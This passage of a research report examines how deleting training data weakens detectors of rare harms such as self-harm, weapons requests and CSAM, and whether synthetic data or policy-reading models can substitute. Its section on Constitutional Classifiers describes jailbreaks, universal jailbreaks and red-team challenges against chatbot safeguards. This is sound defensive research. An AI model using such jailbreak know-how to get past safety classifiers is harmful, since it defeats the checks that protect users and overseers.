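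Differential privacy therefore causes much of the reliability loss that deletion would cause, but does so in advance and for every rare example, including those nobody would have asked to delete. That makes it a poor choice if deletion requests are few. It makes more sense for a self-harm detector whose weights the developer intends to publish, because attackers could then study the weights for as long as they like.

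### How error grows as the collection shrinks

When examples disappear at random, a learning curve gives a rough estimate of the damage. The standard formula is:

error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *n* is the number of positive examples, *a* sets the overall level of error, and *b* determines how quickly error falls as *n* grows. For a rare-harm detector, a useful measure of error is the share of harmful items it misses at a fixed false positive rate.

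Suppose *b* is 0.3 and a detector trained on 500 positive examples misses 10% of harmful items. With 50 examples it would miss about 20%, because 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2. Each deletion does more damage when fewer examples remain. Deleting the first 50 examples raises the share of missed items to only about 10.3%, but deleting 25 of the last 50 raises it from 20% to nearly 25%.

The value of *b* varies a lot between tasks. In 2017 researchers at Baidu measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification, and found values from about 0.07 to 0.35. Over that range, losing nine tenths of the examples would raise error by 17% to 124%. The Baidu collections were far larger than those for most rare harms, and the formula doesn't hold with very few examples, when a model may do little better than guessing. It also doesn't hold with very many,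 when error levels off because some items are ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

A developer therefore has to measure *b* for each detector. One way is to train the detector several times on random sets of 60, 120, 240 and 480 positive examples and plot the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of *n*. The points should lie near a straight line with slope −*b*, though the slope will be uncertain if the evaluation set is small. The developer has to do this before the deletion, because with only 60 examples left there is no way to find out how well the detector would have done with 480.

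### Random and concentrated deletion

The formula treats all positive examples as interchangeable, so it can badly underestimate the damage when a deletion removes many similar ones. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021) compared the two situations in *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, using logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on six public datasets. They deleted part of each dataset and trained a new model on the rest.

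When examples were deleted evenly from all classes, accuracy held up until more than 90% of the data was gone. A few examples of each class were enough to separate the classes about as well as this kind of model could. Accuracy fell much sooner when examples were deleted from only one class, and it fell fastest when they were that class's outliers, the examples with the most extreme values. Deleting outliers from one class lowered accuracy by 10% once between 7.5% and 37.5% of the data was gone, depending on the dataset. The lowest figure comes from MNIST, a collection of images of the ten digits, in which 7.5% of the data is most of the images of one digit.

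The duties to delete apply mainly to harmful items, so almost every deletion removes examples from the positive class. The more reassuring result, for deletions spread evenly across classes, therefore has little bearing on rare-harm detectors. Part of the damage in the experiment came from the class imbalance that one-sided deletion created. Developers can partly offset this by giving the remaining positives more weight in training, but that can't restore a subtype whose examples are all gone.

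Deletions do less harm when they are less concentrated. In *Delete My Account*, Dam, Henzl and Klausner (2023) simulated erasure requests on four tables of records on subjects such as income, contraception and breast lumps. In one scenario, records of malignant lumps were twice as likely to be deleted as records of benign ones, on the assumption that people with a worse diagnosis would be keener to delete it. Biased deletion did more harm than random deletion, but the effect was mostly negligible until about 20% of the records had been deleted. Even the smallest table had 830 records, far more than are available for some categories of harm, and results fluctuated more on the small tables.

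Real deletions of harmful material are likely to be much more concentrated than that. A duty to a victim covers every image of that person, and one child's images may be the only examples of a particular setting or kind of abuse. When a contract with a gaming platform ends, the developer may lose all its examples of how people on that platform write. A legal change in one country can remove most of the examples in one language. A retention limit deletes everything from before a certain date, including examples of any tactic that offenders have stopped using but may return to.

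Suppose six of a detector's 60 positive examples are in Portuguese, as are 10% of the harmful messages it must find. Deleting those six removes 10% of the examples. With *b* = 0.3, the learning curve predicts that a detector that missed 10% of harmful messages before the deletion would miss about 10.3% afterward. But if recall on Portuguese messages fell from 90% to 30%, the detector would miss 16% of all harmful messages and 70% of those in Portuguese.

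### What happened to collections of tweets

Concentrated loss has happened in hate speech research. Twitter's rules generally prevented researchers from publishing the text of large collections of tweets, so many shared only each tweet's ID and label. Anyone training a classifier had to download the tweets again, and could no longer get a tweet if its user had deleted it or Twitter had suspended the account.

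A widely used collection that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016 listed 16,907 tweets, 1,970 of them labelled as racist. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) found that only about 4% of its hateful tweets were missing, and *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) still retrieved 1,939 of the racist ones. But *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection*, published the same year, could retrieve only 17 of them. By 2024, 12 remained, according to *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (Evans, Moniz and Coheur).

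Evans and colleagues could still download 61% of the whole collection. If the losses had been random, about 1,200 racist tweets would have survived. But 1,920 of the racist tweets were missing because their authors' accounts had been suspended, and the team had to abandon the category and use the collection only for sexism. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* had already reported that all the racist tweets it retrieved came from just five of the collection's 1,875 authors.

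The loss may have mattered less than it appears from the numbers, since a classifier trained on five people's tweets could have learned more about how those people write than about racism. The same problem could affect detectors of rare harms, because a few hundred positive examples may come from only a handful of people, which the total count doesn't show.

Another collection that Evans and colleagues used included 7,210 tweets expressing patronising, outwardly friendly sexism. Of these, 2,411 were still online, but most were duplicates. Only 631 distinct tweets remained, and the researchers dropped them too. A developer who checks what a deletion has left should therefore count distinct examples, because duplicates can hide how much has been lost.

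Other studies confirm that harmful and controversial posts disappear faster than ordinary ones:

| Study | Harmful or controversial tweets still available | Comparison tweets still available |
|---|---|---|
| *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) | 38% of abusive tweets | 55% of other tweets |
| Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* | 15% of tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory | 61% of a random sample |
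| Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* | 36% in sensitive collections | 78% in other collections |

Küpfer also tried to repeat a study of violent tweets around the 2020 US election, using the 16.5% that were still available. The results differed significantly from the original study's, and violent tweets no longer peaked at the same times. By contrast, Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, could still retrieve 81% of 147 million tweets about public events such as elections and storms. The wording of the remaining tweets was still largely representative of the full set, so a classifier trained on them would probably have lost little reliability.

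The tweets disappeared partly because they were harmful, which is also why training examples for rare-harm detectors get deleted. But Twitter's moderators missed some hateful tweets, which researchers could keep using, whereas a company that follows the rules on CSAM deletes every example it knows about.

### The delayed loss

A detector that a company keeps after deleting its examples gets worse only gradually, as the content changes, and the company may not notice.

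*Non-Parametric Temporal Adaptation for Social Media Topic Classification* (2022) measured this kind of decline on a harmless task, predicting the hashtags in tweets. A classifier trained on three weeks of tweets from the start of 2021 was tested every four weeks for the rest of the year. On average, its five best guesses included 14.8% of the hashtags that people had used, while those of classifiers retrained on the three weeks before each test included 23.3%. New hashtags that the old classifier could not predict account for some of the gap. But another kind of model, which could generate hashtags it had never seen, fell behind by a similar amount without retraining.

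Hashtags follow the news, so they change faster than the ways people express despair. A self-harm detector should therefore lose accuracy more slowly than a hashtag model. But some people try to evade detectors for CSAM and weapons requests, and a new method that works may spread quickly.

Fresh examples help but can't fully replace the old ones. A detector retrained only on this year's cases may fail to recognise last year's. Continuing to train the old model on new cases carries a similar risk, because nothing in the new data reinforces what the model learned before.

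The developer also loses the ability to investigate failures. Suppose a charity complains that a detector overlooks suicidal messages from teenage boys. After deleting the training examples, the developer can still confirm the problem by testing new messages, but can't count how many examples came from boys or check whether annotators labelled them consistently, and so can't tell what caused it. Nobody can relabel the deleted examples, either, when a law or policy changes the definition of the harm.

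Replacing the detector with a better kind of model is harder still. Parameters from one design usually don't fit another, so the new model has to learn from examples. The old detector can label new content to train the new model, but it will also pass on its mistakes, and its labels give no information about the types of harm it misses.

A system is easier to update if it keeps its examples separate from its parameters. The hashtag study also tested a nearest-neighbour system, which compares each new tweet with stored ones and suggests the hashtags of the most similar ones. Removing a tweet from the store took minutes, whereas retraining the classifier took about a week. After random deletions of 20%, 50% and 80% of the stored tweets, the system got worse only gradually, and it still outperformed a classifier trained with no tweets deleted. This design would suit a company that receives occasional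 erasure requests, but not one that must delete every example, because the store would be empty.

### Do pretrained models need fewer examples?

Much of this evidence comes from models trained from scratch or from very simple classifiers. Developers now usually start from a model already trained on general text or images. This weakens a central assumption of Feldman's argument, that a model can't recognise a subtype until it has been trained on an example of it. A language model already trained on Portuguese, teenage slang and song lyrics may recognise a suicidal message in a form that appears in none of the detector's training examples.

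Some detectors now need no training examples. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free models that read a written policy and decide whether a piece of content breaks it. OpenAI recommended them for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier. It also reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better, and that the models were too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. General models have improved a lot since then, so the gap in quality may have narrowed. For most rare harms, few developers have tens of thousands of real examples, so the comparison seldom matters in practice.

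The benefit is probably smaller for CSAM. Developers of general image models try to keep abuse images out of the training data, so their models have learned less that is relevant to detecting them. A written policy is also of limited help in judging whether someone in a picture is 17 or 19.

Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. The number was so much lower because the frozen layers had already learned from the rare images. A developer who fine-tunes an entire network on abuse images and later retrains only the last layer would probably leave most of the memorised information in place. If the frozen layers were trained only on public data, they contain nothing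 from the positive examples, and the experiment doesn't show how much reliability the detector would lose without those examples.

Even a detector that works from a written policy depends indirectly on real cases. Its developers need them to choose a threshold, to check that it raises few enough false alarms, and to decide what the policy should cover. An analyst who has read 40 suicidal messages can describe the unusual ones in a paragraph that identifies nobody, and the company can keep that paragraph after deleting the messages. If it deletes them before anyone has written the paragraph, the policy will cover only the forms of distress that its authors already had in mind.

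## Can synthetic text replace deleted bioweapon and self-harm examples?

A developer who has to delete real examples can instead train a detector on synthetic ones written by a language model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, trains its detectors of weapons requests this way and runs them on live traffic. But its published results don't show whether real requests would have trained them better. In small tests by researchers studying self-harm, training on generated posts worked almost as well as training on real ones. Developers of CSAM detectors can't use this method, because generating abuse images is a crime.

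### Training from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's method. Its purpose is to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a chatbot to answer questions it would normally refuse. The method has five steps:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the content the detector should flag and the content it should leave alone.
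2. A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes prompts for each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in, since a refusal labelled as harmful would teach the detector the wrong lesson.
4. Software adds variety by translating, rewording and restyling the items, including in styles that people use to get past filters.
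5. The developers add ordinary harmless prompts and fine-tune language models on the whole collection. One model checks users' prompts, and another checks the chatbot's answers as it writes them.

For a detector of chemical weapons content, the harmful categories covered obtaining, making and delivering the most tightly controlled agents. The harmless list was much longer and included school chemistry, common medicines, soap-making, and activities that share vocabulary with weapons work, such as purifying natural gas. It also included serious harms unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing scams, because this detector only had to identify chemical weapons content.

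Training on examples from the harmless list improved detection by more than 40%, even though both versions of the detector also trained on a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. This is probably because the team had to keep false alarms below a set limit. A detector that confuses soap-making with weapons production needs a higher threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more real harm.

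The team also had a model invent new attacks and harmless counterparts. Some of the counterparts were so similar to the forbidden content that their labels became unreliable, so the team left this material out of the later version.

None of these steps requires a real weapons request, and even the harmless prompts came from contractors rather than users. A duty to delete users' data therefore damages such a detector much less, because the constitution contains nobody's data and the company can use it to generate a new collection at any time. If the definition of the harm changes, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

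However, the generated collection is itself dangerous, because it contains detailed harmful answers that a thief might find at least as useful as a log of real requests. The company can reduce that risk by deleting the collection after training and generating it again when needed. Few other organisations could do the same, because they would need a capable model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

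### Results for weapons requests

Anthropic first tested a prototype by having 183 active participants look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found one that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

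Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the improved version was far less strict, raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. It blocked more than 95% of 10,000 generated attack prompts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone, and required 23.7% more computing. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got through all eight questions within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

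*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which was also trained on synthetic text. A first check, which takes very little compute, monitors the chatbot's internal activity during every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the prompt and the answer together. In a month-long trial on live traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

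The system uses 40 times less computation than a compute-heavy intermediate version that the same team had built, but only about 29 times less than the older design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it now uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run the chatbot.

Much of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% may come from different thresholds, models or traffic rather than from the new architecture. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused only 0.073%.

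The 2025 and 2026 figures don't compare synthetic with real training examples. To make that comparison, a company would have to train two copies of the same detector, one on generated requests and one on real ones, and test both on unseen real requests. Anthropic's tests measure how well a whole system resists people trying to break it for a prize. Those people may be more skilled than typical attackers, and they worked on questions Anthropic chose. The results also don't isolate biological weapons, because the 2025 automated tests covered only chemical weapons and the 2026 tests combined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions.

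A refusal rate is weak evidence of how many attackers a detector catches. At 0.05%, the system would flag 5,000 of 10 million exchanges. If 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at most 2% of the flagged exchanges would be harmful, even if the system caught all 100. The company can measure the 0.05% accurately because real harmless traffic is plentiful, but it can't count the harmful exchanges that the system missed.

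False alarms are also more common on advanced questions. The 2025 classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are closer to doctoral level. A low overall rate can therefore hide a much higher rate for scientists. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same detection rate, so this problem should shrink as models improve.

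### Generated posts about suicide

For self-harm, researchers have been able to train detectors on generated text and test them on real posts. In *Socially Aware Synthetic Data Generation for Suicidal Ideation Detection*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2024) had three language models write posts about themes linked to suicide in psychology research. They then trained detectors on the generated posts, on real Reddit posts, and on mixtures of the two.

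Each detector received an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. On real test posts, detectors trained only on real posts scored from 0.75 to 0.87, depending on the model. Detectors trained only on generated posts scored 0.82. Adding 30% of the real training posts to the generated ones raised the score to 0.88, slightly above the best score from real posts alone.

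This is encouraging for a developer who has to delete most, but not all, of a collection. But the real collection covered only 490 Reddit users. If the test used a fifth of them, as the team's next study did, a difference of 0.01 would represent about one person. Every user in the collection had posted on a forum about suicide, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms the detectors would raise among ordinary messages.

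In *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025) compared three Reddit collections with risk factors from 51 reviews of psychology research to find subjects that real posts rarely covered. For example, an automatic topic search found racism in only one of the collections. The researchers filled such gaps with 748 synthetic posts generated with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model.

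Adding synthetic posts to the training data raised F1 from 0.87 to 0.91 on real posts, and from 0.70 to 0.90 on synthetic ones. It is hard to tell whether the larger gain came from learning about neglected subjects or from learning how GPT-3.5 Turbo writes. Two expert annotators changed 10% of the labels that the model had assigned. Without this check, the training data would have included about 75 wrong labels.

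*SynSym* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) started with only a list of 14 psychiatric symptoms, including suicidal thoughts, and a short description of each. A language model divided each symptom into at least ten narrower ideas, and the researchers edited the results. The model then wrote 50 first-person statements for each idea, half in clinical language and half in everyday language. It also wrote posts that combined several symptoms, using medical research on which symptoms tend to occur together. Finally, the model rated how well each item matched its label on a five-point scale, and the researchers discarded those that scored 1 or 2.

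This produced 18,254 items, with at least 1,186 for every symptom. In the three real collections the team used for comparison, the rarest symptoms had 46 to 195 examples. Detectors trained only on the generated text performed about as well as detectors trained on real text, and further training on real text improved them.

The real collections are a weak baseline, however, because many of their labels are doubtful. A mental health professional relabelled part of one collection for an earlier study, and the new labels agreed with the original ones barely more often than they would by chance. A detector trained on synthetic text could match one trained on such labels and still be worse than one trained on a few hundred cases that clinicians labelled carefully.

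Both teams also generated standalone posts, but signs of risk can be spread across several conversations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), another study of synthetic posts about suicide, leaves the question of how a person's language changes over time to future research. To fully replace deleted conversations, a developer would need to generate believable histories of one person's conversations over weeks, including the harmless ones.

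### A dataset with four positives

A more extreme test had only four positive examples among 655 usable records. Visweswaraiah, Banerjee and Romine (2025), in *Handling Extreme Class Imbalance*, tried to identify which children in a large US study had attempted suicide. They used survey scores for panic and suicidal thoughts, along with each child's sex, but no text.

The researchers generated 126 artificial positives and 134 artificial negatives with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of models in which one generates records and the other classifies records as real or artificial. They then trained three standard kinds of classifier on real records and three more on artificial ones, and tested all six on 130 real negatives and one real positive.

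| Classifier | Trained on real records | Trained on artificial records |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Caught the case, 20 false alarms | Caught the case, 87 false alarms |
| Support vector machine | Caught the case, 31 false alarms | Caught the case, 33 false alarms |
| Random forest | Missed the case, no false alarms | Caught the case, 85 false alarms |

Visweswaraiah and colleagues see promise in the random forest's improvement, but the improved version flagged 85 of the 130 children who had not attempted suicide, about 65%. Flagging 65% of children at random would have caught the single positive case about two times in three. The other two classifiers had already caught it after training on real records, and the artificial records only increased their false alarms.

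The test contained only one positive, so measured recall could only be 0% or 100%. At 95% confidence, catching that one case is compatible with a true recall as low as 2.5%. Even catching all four cases would be compatible with a true recall as low as 40%. It is also unclear from the paper whether the GAN was trained on the test case, which would have made the test easier than it should have been.

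The 126 artificial positives cannot contain more information about children who attempt suicide than the four real ones did. Three of the four real children were girls, but most of the artificial positives were boys. The GAN produced too many boys overall, and four real cases were too few to correct this.

A handful of real cases is still useful. One missed case is enough to prove that a detector has a blind spot, as it was for the random forest trained on real records. If the cases are messages, an expert can read them and add what they reveal to a list of rules. But a developer can't use four cases to estimate recall, choose between methods or learn how varied the harm is.

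### Typical examples and missing ones

Generated examples tend to show the most recognisable form of a harm. The best measurement of this comes from an image study, *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), although its subjects were injuries and faulty welds. The researchers had 362 photographs of actors and medical dummies with simulated wounds. They used seven image generators to expand the training data to 2,000 images per category. For comparison, they also expanded it with AugMix, a simple method that distorts and blends copies of the real images.

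No generator consistently did better than AugMix across the five kinds of injury. OpenAI's image generator gave the best result for severe bleeding, with an average recall of 82.5% across the categories, probably because its exaggerated wounds were easy to recognise. For torso injuries, it reached only 47%, which is worse than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues then selected about 50 of the best images from each of five generators and used them to test classifiers trained on real images and AugMix copies. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on the generated images than on matching real ones. Adding the selected images to the real training data produced modest and inconsistent gains. A test on welds, with 500 real images per category, gave a similar result. AugMix reached 80.5%, and the five generators reached 75.4% to 77.8%.

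AugMix works by distorting real images, so a developer who has deleted all of them can't use it. A mediocre synthetic collection may still be better than nothing in that case. The gap between synthetic and real data may be smaller for text, because language models were trained on a great deal of writing about suicide, while image generators were probably trained on few realistic mass-casualty scenes. But a developer who tests a self-harm detector on generated messages will probably overestimate how well it works on real ones.

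Quality checks can make synthetic text even more typical. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) describes an attempt to generate indirect messages that never mention death. A language model turned explicit thoughts into hints and placed them in realistic situations, such as a factory closing. Two annotators read each text, and the researchers kept only the roughly 1,300 in which both recognised suicidal thoughts. This removes mistakes, but also messages subtle enough that the annotators disagreed, which are some of the cases a detector most needs help with.

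Synthetic text also inherits its generator's gaps. Kang and colleagues found that language models often avoid explicit terms for suicide and self-harm, even when asked for direct statements, and instead write something vague, such as a wish to disappear. They used the clinical style to correct this. For the equivalent problem with weapons, Anthropic used a model that doesn't refuse.

Gaps in the model's information are harder to notice. *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (2024) used GPT-3 to generate posts about the causes of depression in people of different races and genders, then compared them with 2,607 survey answers from patients. The posts reproduced only part of the pattern in the patients' answers. If a model lacks information about what distresses older immigrants, for instance, generating another thousand posts won't supply it, and neither will having the model check its own work.

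This matters most for the rare types of message that a detector can learn only from examples. A synthetic collection may contain thousands of open statements of despair and none that use a private code from one online community. A model can't reproduce that code if it appeared only in messages the company has deleted, and it can't reproduce slang that is newer than its training data. Synthetic text is therefore better at replacing common examples, which a detector could often do without, than unusual ones.

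### Does the generated text have to be deleted too?

Whether a duty to delete extends to synthetic text depends mainly on how much of a real record survives in it.

| How the developer produced the text | What may survive from a real record | Should it be deleted too? |
|---|---|---|
| From general rules | Normally nothing | Usually not |
| From themes found across many records | Little, if no detail comes from one person | Usually not, after a check |
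| By rewording a single record | The person's story | Usually yes |
| With a generator trained on the records | Anything from nothing to a near-copy | Depends on a check of the text and the generator |

A model may reword every sentence of a message and still keep the combination of details that identifies its author. If it does, the GDPR applies to the new text as it did to the original, so an erasure request should cover both.

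Developers may include real examples in their prompts without regarding the output as a copy. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), a study of generated cyberbullying, reports that the 2024 research on suicidal posts used prompts both with and without sample posts. Samples make generated text more realistic, but the model may repeat personal details from them.

Generators trained on real records can do the same. In the image study, one generator was trained only on the injury photographs, and about 1.3% of its severe-bleeding images were closer to a training photograph than any two real photographs were to each other. The risk is greater when examples are rare, because a generator trained on only a few cases has little else to copy. An unusual detail in the output is also easier to trace when only one person could have supplied it.

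Generating synthetic text from summaries reduces the risk of identifying the people in the original data. *Synthetic Data Generation with LLM for Improved Depression Prediction* (2024) started from recorded clinical interviews. A model summarised each interview, then used the summary to write an artificial one with a different depression score. The researchers tested whether the artificial interviews protected participants from identification and judged the protection satisfactory. Such tests can find close copies but may miss a recognisable life story told in different words.

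Generating synthetic examples from personal data is a use of that data, even if the output identifies nobody, so the developer needs a legal basis for it and must do it before the deletion deadline. The EU regulation on scanning private messages doesn't let providers store flagged content to generate synthetic examples. In the United States, the FTC has ordered companies to destroy models and could plausibly extend such orders to synthetic text. A contract may also require a company to delete anything derived from a customer's data.

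Developers can make later erasure requests easier to handle by recording, under a random code, which real records contributed to each synthetic item. Without this link, a company may have to search thousands of synthetic messages for traces of one person after deleting the only text it could compare them with.

### Models that read a policy

Another option is to use a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, that reads a written policy instead of learning from training examples. The company then has no collection of positive examples to delete, and any change to the policy applies to the next message.

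The two gpt-oss-safeguard models made many mistakes when OpenAI released them in 2025. In one of the company's own tests, a model had to apply several policies to the same content and get all of them right. The larger model succeeded about 46% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. The test covered a mixture of policies, so it does not measure recall on weapons requests or self-harm. Newer models would probably do better.

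The closest published comparison for weapons is in the 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of harmful chemical weapons content and asked it to judge prompts and answers. They tested it with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 examples from the synthetic training data. Smaller models fine-tuned on the synthetic data blocked more attacks than any of these three versions, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. Adding examples to the instructions generally helped, but each one made every check longer.

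The models in that comparison date from 2024, and a current model might follow the same instructions much better. Its running cost would still be a problem on a large platform. The 2026 Anthropic system suggests a solution, since its cheap first check passes only about one exchange in 18 to the larger classifier. At that rate, a company with 10 million messages would need to run a slow policy-reading model on about 550,000 of them. But any harmful message that the first check missed would never reach the slow model.

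A policy-reading model may also apply a definition of harm it learned earlier instead of the policy's. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from different starting models, those already trained to refuse harmful requests did worse than those without that training, probably because they had learned broader definitions, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous. A company that wants to flag suicidal intent but not grief or fiction could have the same problem.

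Both approaches still need real cases to check their rules and thresholds. Sharma and colleagues used real conversations to find a threshold that kept the false alarm rate acceptable, and they recommend revising the constitution whenever tests expose a weakness. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may tune their detector to a narrow set of cases.

Suppose a developer chooses a threshold that catches 95% of generated suicidal messages. If real messages are less explicit and tend to score lower, the same threshold might catch only 70% of them. The developer would still measure 95% in testing and could not discover the difference from the written policy.

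## How can a CSAM detector be built without CSAM?

Synthetic examples are rarely a lawful substitute for deleted CSAM. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* distinguishes realistic and photorealistic images from cartoon-like ones. A detector of photographs needs the realistic kinds, which the law restricts most.

In the United States, the federal definition of child pornography includes computer-generated images that viewers can't distinguish from pictures of a real minor. A separate law covers obscene images of children who don't exist. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin held that the Constitution protected one defendant's private possession of such images at home, but let the charge of producing them stand. The government appealed. The ruling wouldn't help a company, which would have to produce the images. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation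 without Generation*, point out that even attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the US.

In England and Wales, a realistic computer-made image of child sexual abuse is a "pseudo-photograph" and is as illegal as a real photograph. Possessing some drawings is also illegal. The EU's 2011 directive covers realistic images of children who don't exist. Member states may exempt people who make such images solely for private use, without real abuse material and with no risk of spreading them, but a company's training project is not private use.

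### Splitting the problem into lawful parts

Most developers without access to CSAM therefore train on proxy tasks, which are lawful tasks whose solutions help detect CSAM. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) named this approach in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*. They argue that a good proxy task should also imitate the conditions of police work, such as few labelled examples and limited computing power. Even organisations that hold CSAM may need proxy tasks because, according to Coelho and colleagues, the UK government forbids anyone, including the police, to train models on its national database of abuse images.

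The simplest design uses one model trained on legal adult pornography to recognise sexual content and another trained on ordinary photographs to recognise children. It flags an image only if both models respond. *Computer vision-based CSAM screening* describes a Spanish system that combines face detection, age estimation and a pornography classifier in this way. Its developers had no real CSAM, so they could measure its speed and false alarms but not its recall.

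The rule misses an image if either model misses it. If each model catches 90% of abuse images and their misses are independent, the rule catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If the child detector must first find a face, and succeeds 90% of the time, the rule catches only 73%.

The two models' misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because a dark or blurred picture can cause both models to miss it. If each model has 90% recall, their combined recall is between 80%, if they never miss the same image, and 90%, if they always miss the same ones. If each has 70% recall, the range is 40% to 70%.

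False alarms are harder to predict. If one model wrongly flags 2% of harmless images and the other 5%, both would flag only 0.1% if their errors were independent. But adult pornography is sexual content, so only the child detector can prevent a false alarm. Suppose 200,000 of a platform's 10 million uploads are legal pornography. If the first model flags 90% of them and the second misclassifies 5% of those as pictures of children, pornography alone produces 9,000 false alarms. If the uploads also include 100 abuse images and the system detects 81, its precision is below 1%. Family photographs do show children, so for them only the sexual-content model can prevent a false alarm.

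A less strict rule can recover some of the misses. *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2020) describes 4NSEEK, a European project that built a forensic tool for police. The tool combines the results of a file name classifier, a pornography detector, a detector of sexual organs and an age estimator into a score from 0 to 9. A strong result from one part can make up for a weak result from another, but this also produces more false alarms.

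### Ages close to 18

A person's legal status changes on their eighteenth birthday without any sudden change in their appearance. People mature at different rates, so some 16-year-olds look older than some 20-year-olds. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST reported that the best age estimation program it had tested on visa photographs was wrong by about three years on average.

Suppose a program's age estimates have errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, which corresponds to an average error of about three. The program would classify a 10-year-old as an adult about 2% of the time, but a 17-year-old about 40% of the time. Flagging everyone who appears to be under 25 would cut the misses among 17-year-olds to about 2%. But the program would then flag about 77% of 22-year-olds, and a lot of legal pornography shows people in their early twenties.

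More training data won't fully solve this, because labels near the boundary are often poor. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* that some public collections group people into age ranges such as 15 to 20, so their labels can't separate minors from adults. In their own dataset, annotators labelled apparent age because many countries' laws refer to it. A 17-year-old who looks 20 is therefore labelled an adult, and a detector with a perfect score on the dataset could still miss that person.

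### What adult pornography can't teach

Abuse images also differ from adult pornography in what they show. Coelho and colleagues cite interviews in which police officers said that nudity alone doesn't make a picture indecent. The child's pose, and other images of the same victim found with the picture, can be better evidence. A pornography classifier may therefore miss a sexualised picture with little nudity and flag an innocent one from a bath or a beach.

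Adult material is still useful as a supplement. Gutfeter and colleagues got their best result after adding adult pornography and extra neutral pictures to the Polish hotline's images. But tests on adult material show little about how well a detector finds CSAM. Despite the title of their paper, Al-Nabki and colleagues used no abuse material when they tested a Yahoo pornography classifier on 3,000 adult pornographic images and 3,000 others. The classifier sorted 74% of them correctly, but its recall on CSAM could be higher or lower.

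Better evidence comes from RCPD, a test collection held by Brazil's Federal Police. Of its 2,138 images, 836 show abuse, 286 are adult pornography and the rest are harmless. Researchers send their software to the police, who run it and return the results. *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compiles scores for several systems. One of them, *Attention over scene graphs*, converts each image into a network of objects and the relations between them.

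| System | Main clues | Use of real CSAM in building it | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuDetective | Nudity | None | 41.2% | 78.7% |
| Brazilian system from 2018 | Pornography and age | None | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| *Attention over scene graphs* | Objects and their relations | Fine-tuning | 76.6% | Not given |
| Coelho and colleagues | Type of room | Five examples for comparison | 91.0% | 60.6% |
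| Ernesto and colleagues | Seven models | Training the last stage | 87.5% | 88.6% |

The teams divided the images differently, so small gaps between the scores mean little, though large ones probably matter. Adding an age estimator to pornography detection raised recall over nudity detection alone, but the combination still missed more than a third of the abuse images. The systems with higher recall all used at least a few real examples.

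### Rooms, poses and objects

Coelho and colleagues chose recognising types of room as a proxy task because police officers use the surroundings as a clue and abuse seldom takes place in public. Their model learned from public photographs to measure how similar two scenes are. It classifies a new image by comparing it with five labelled examples of each type of room. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so real abuse images can serve as the examples without leaving any trace in the model.

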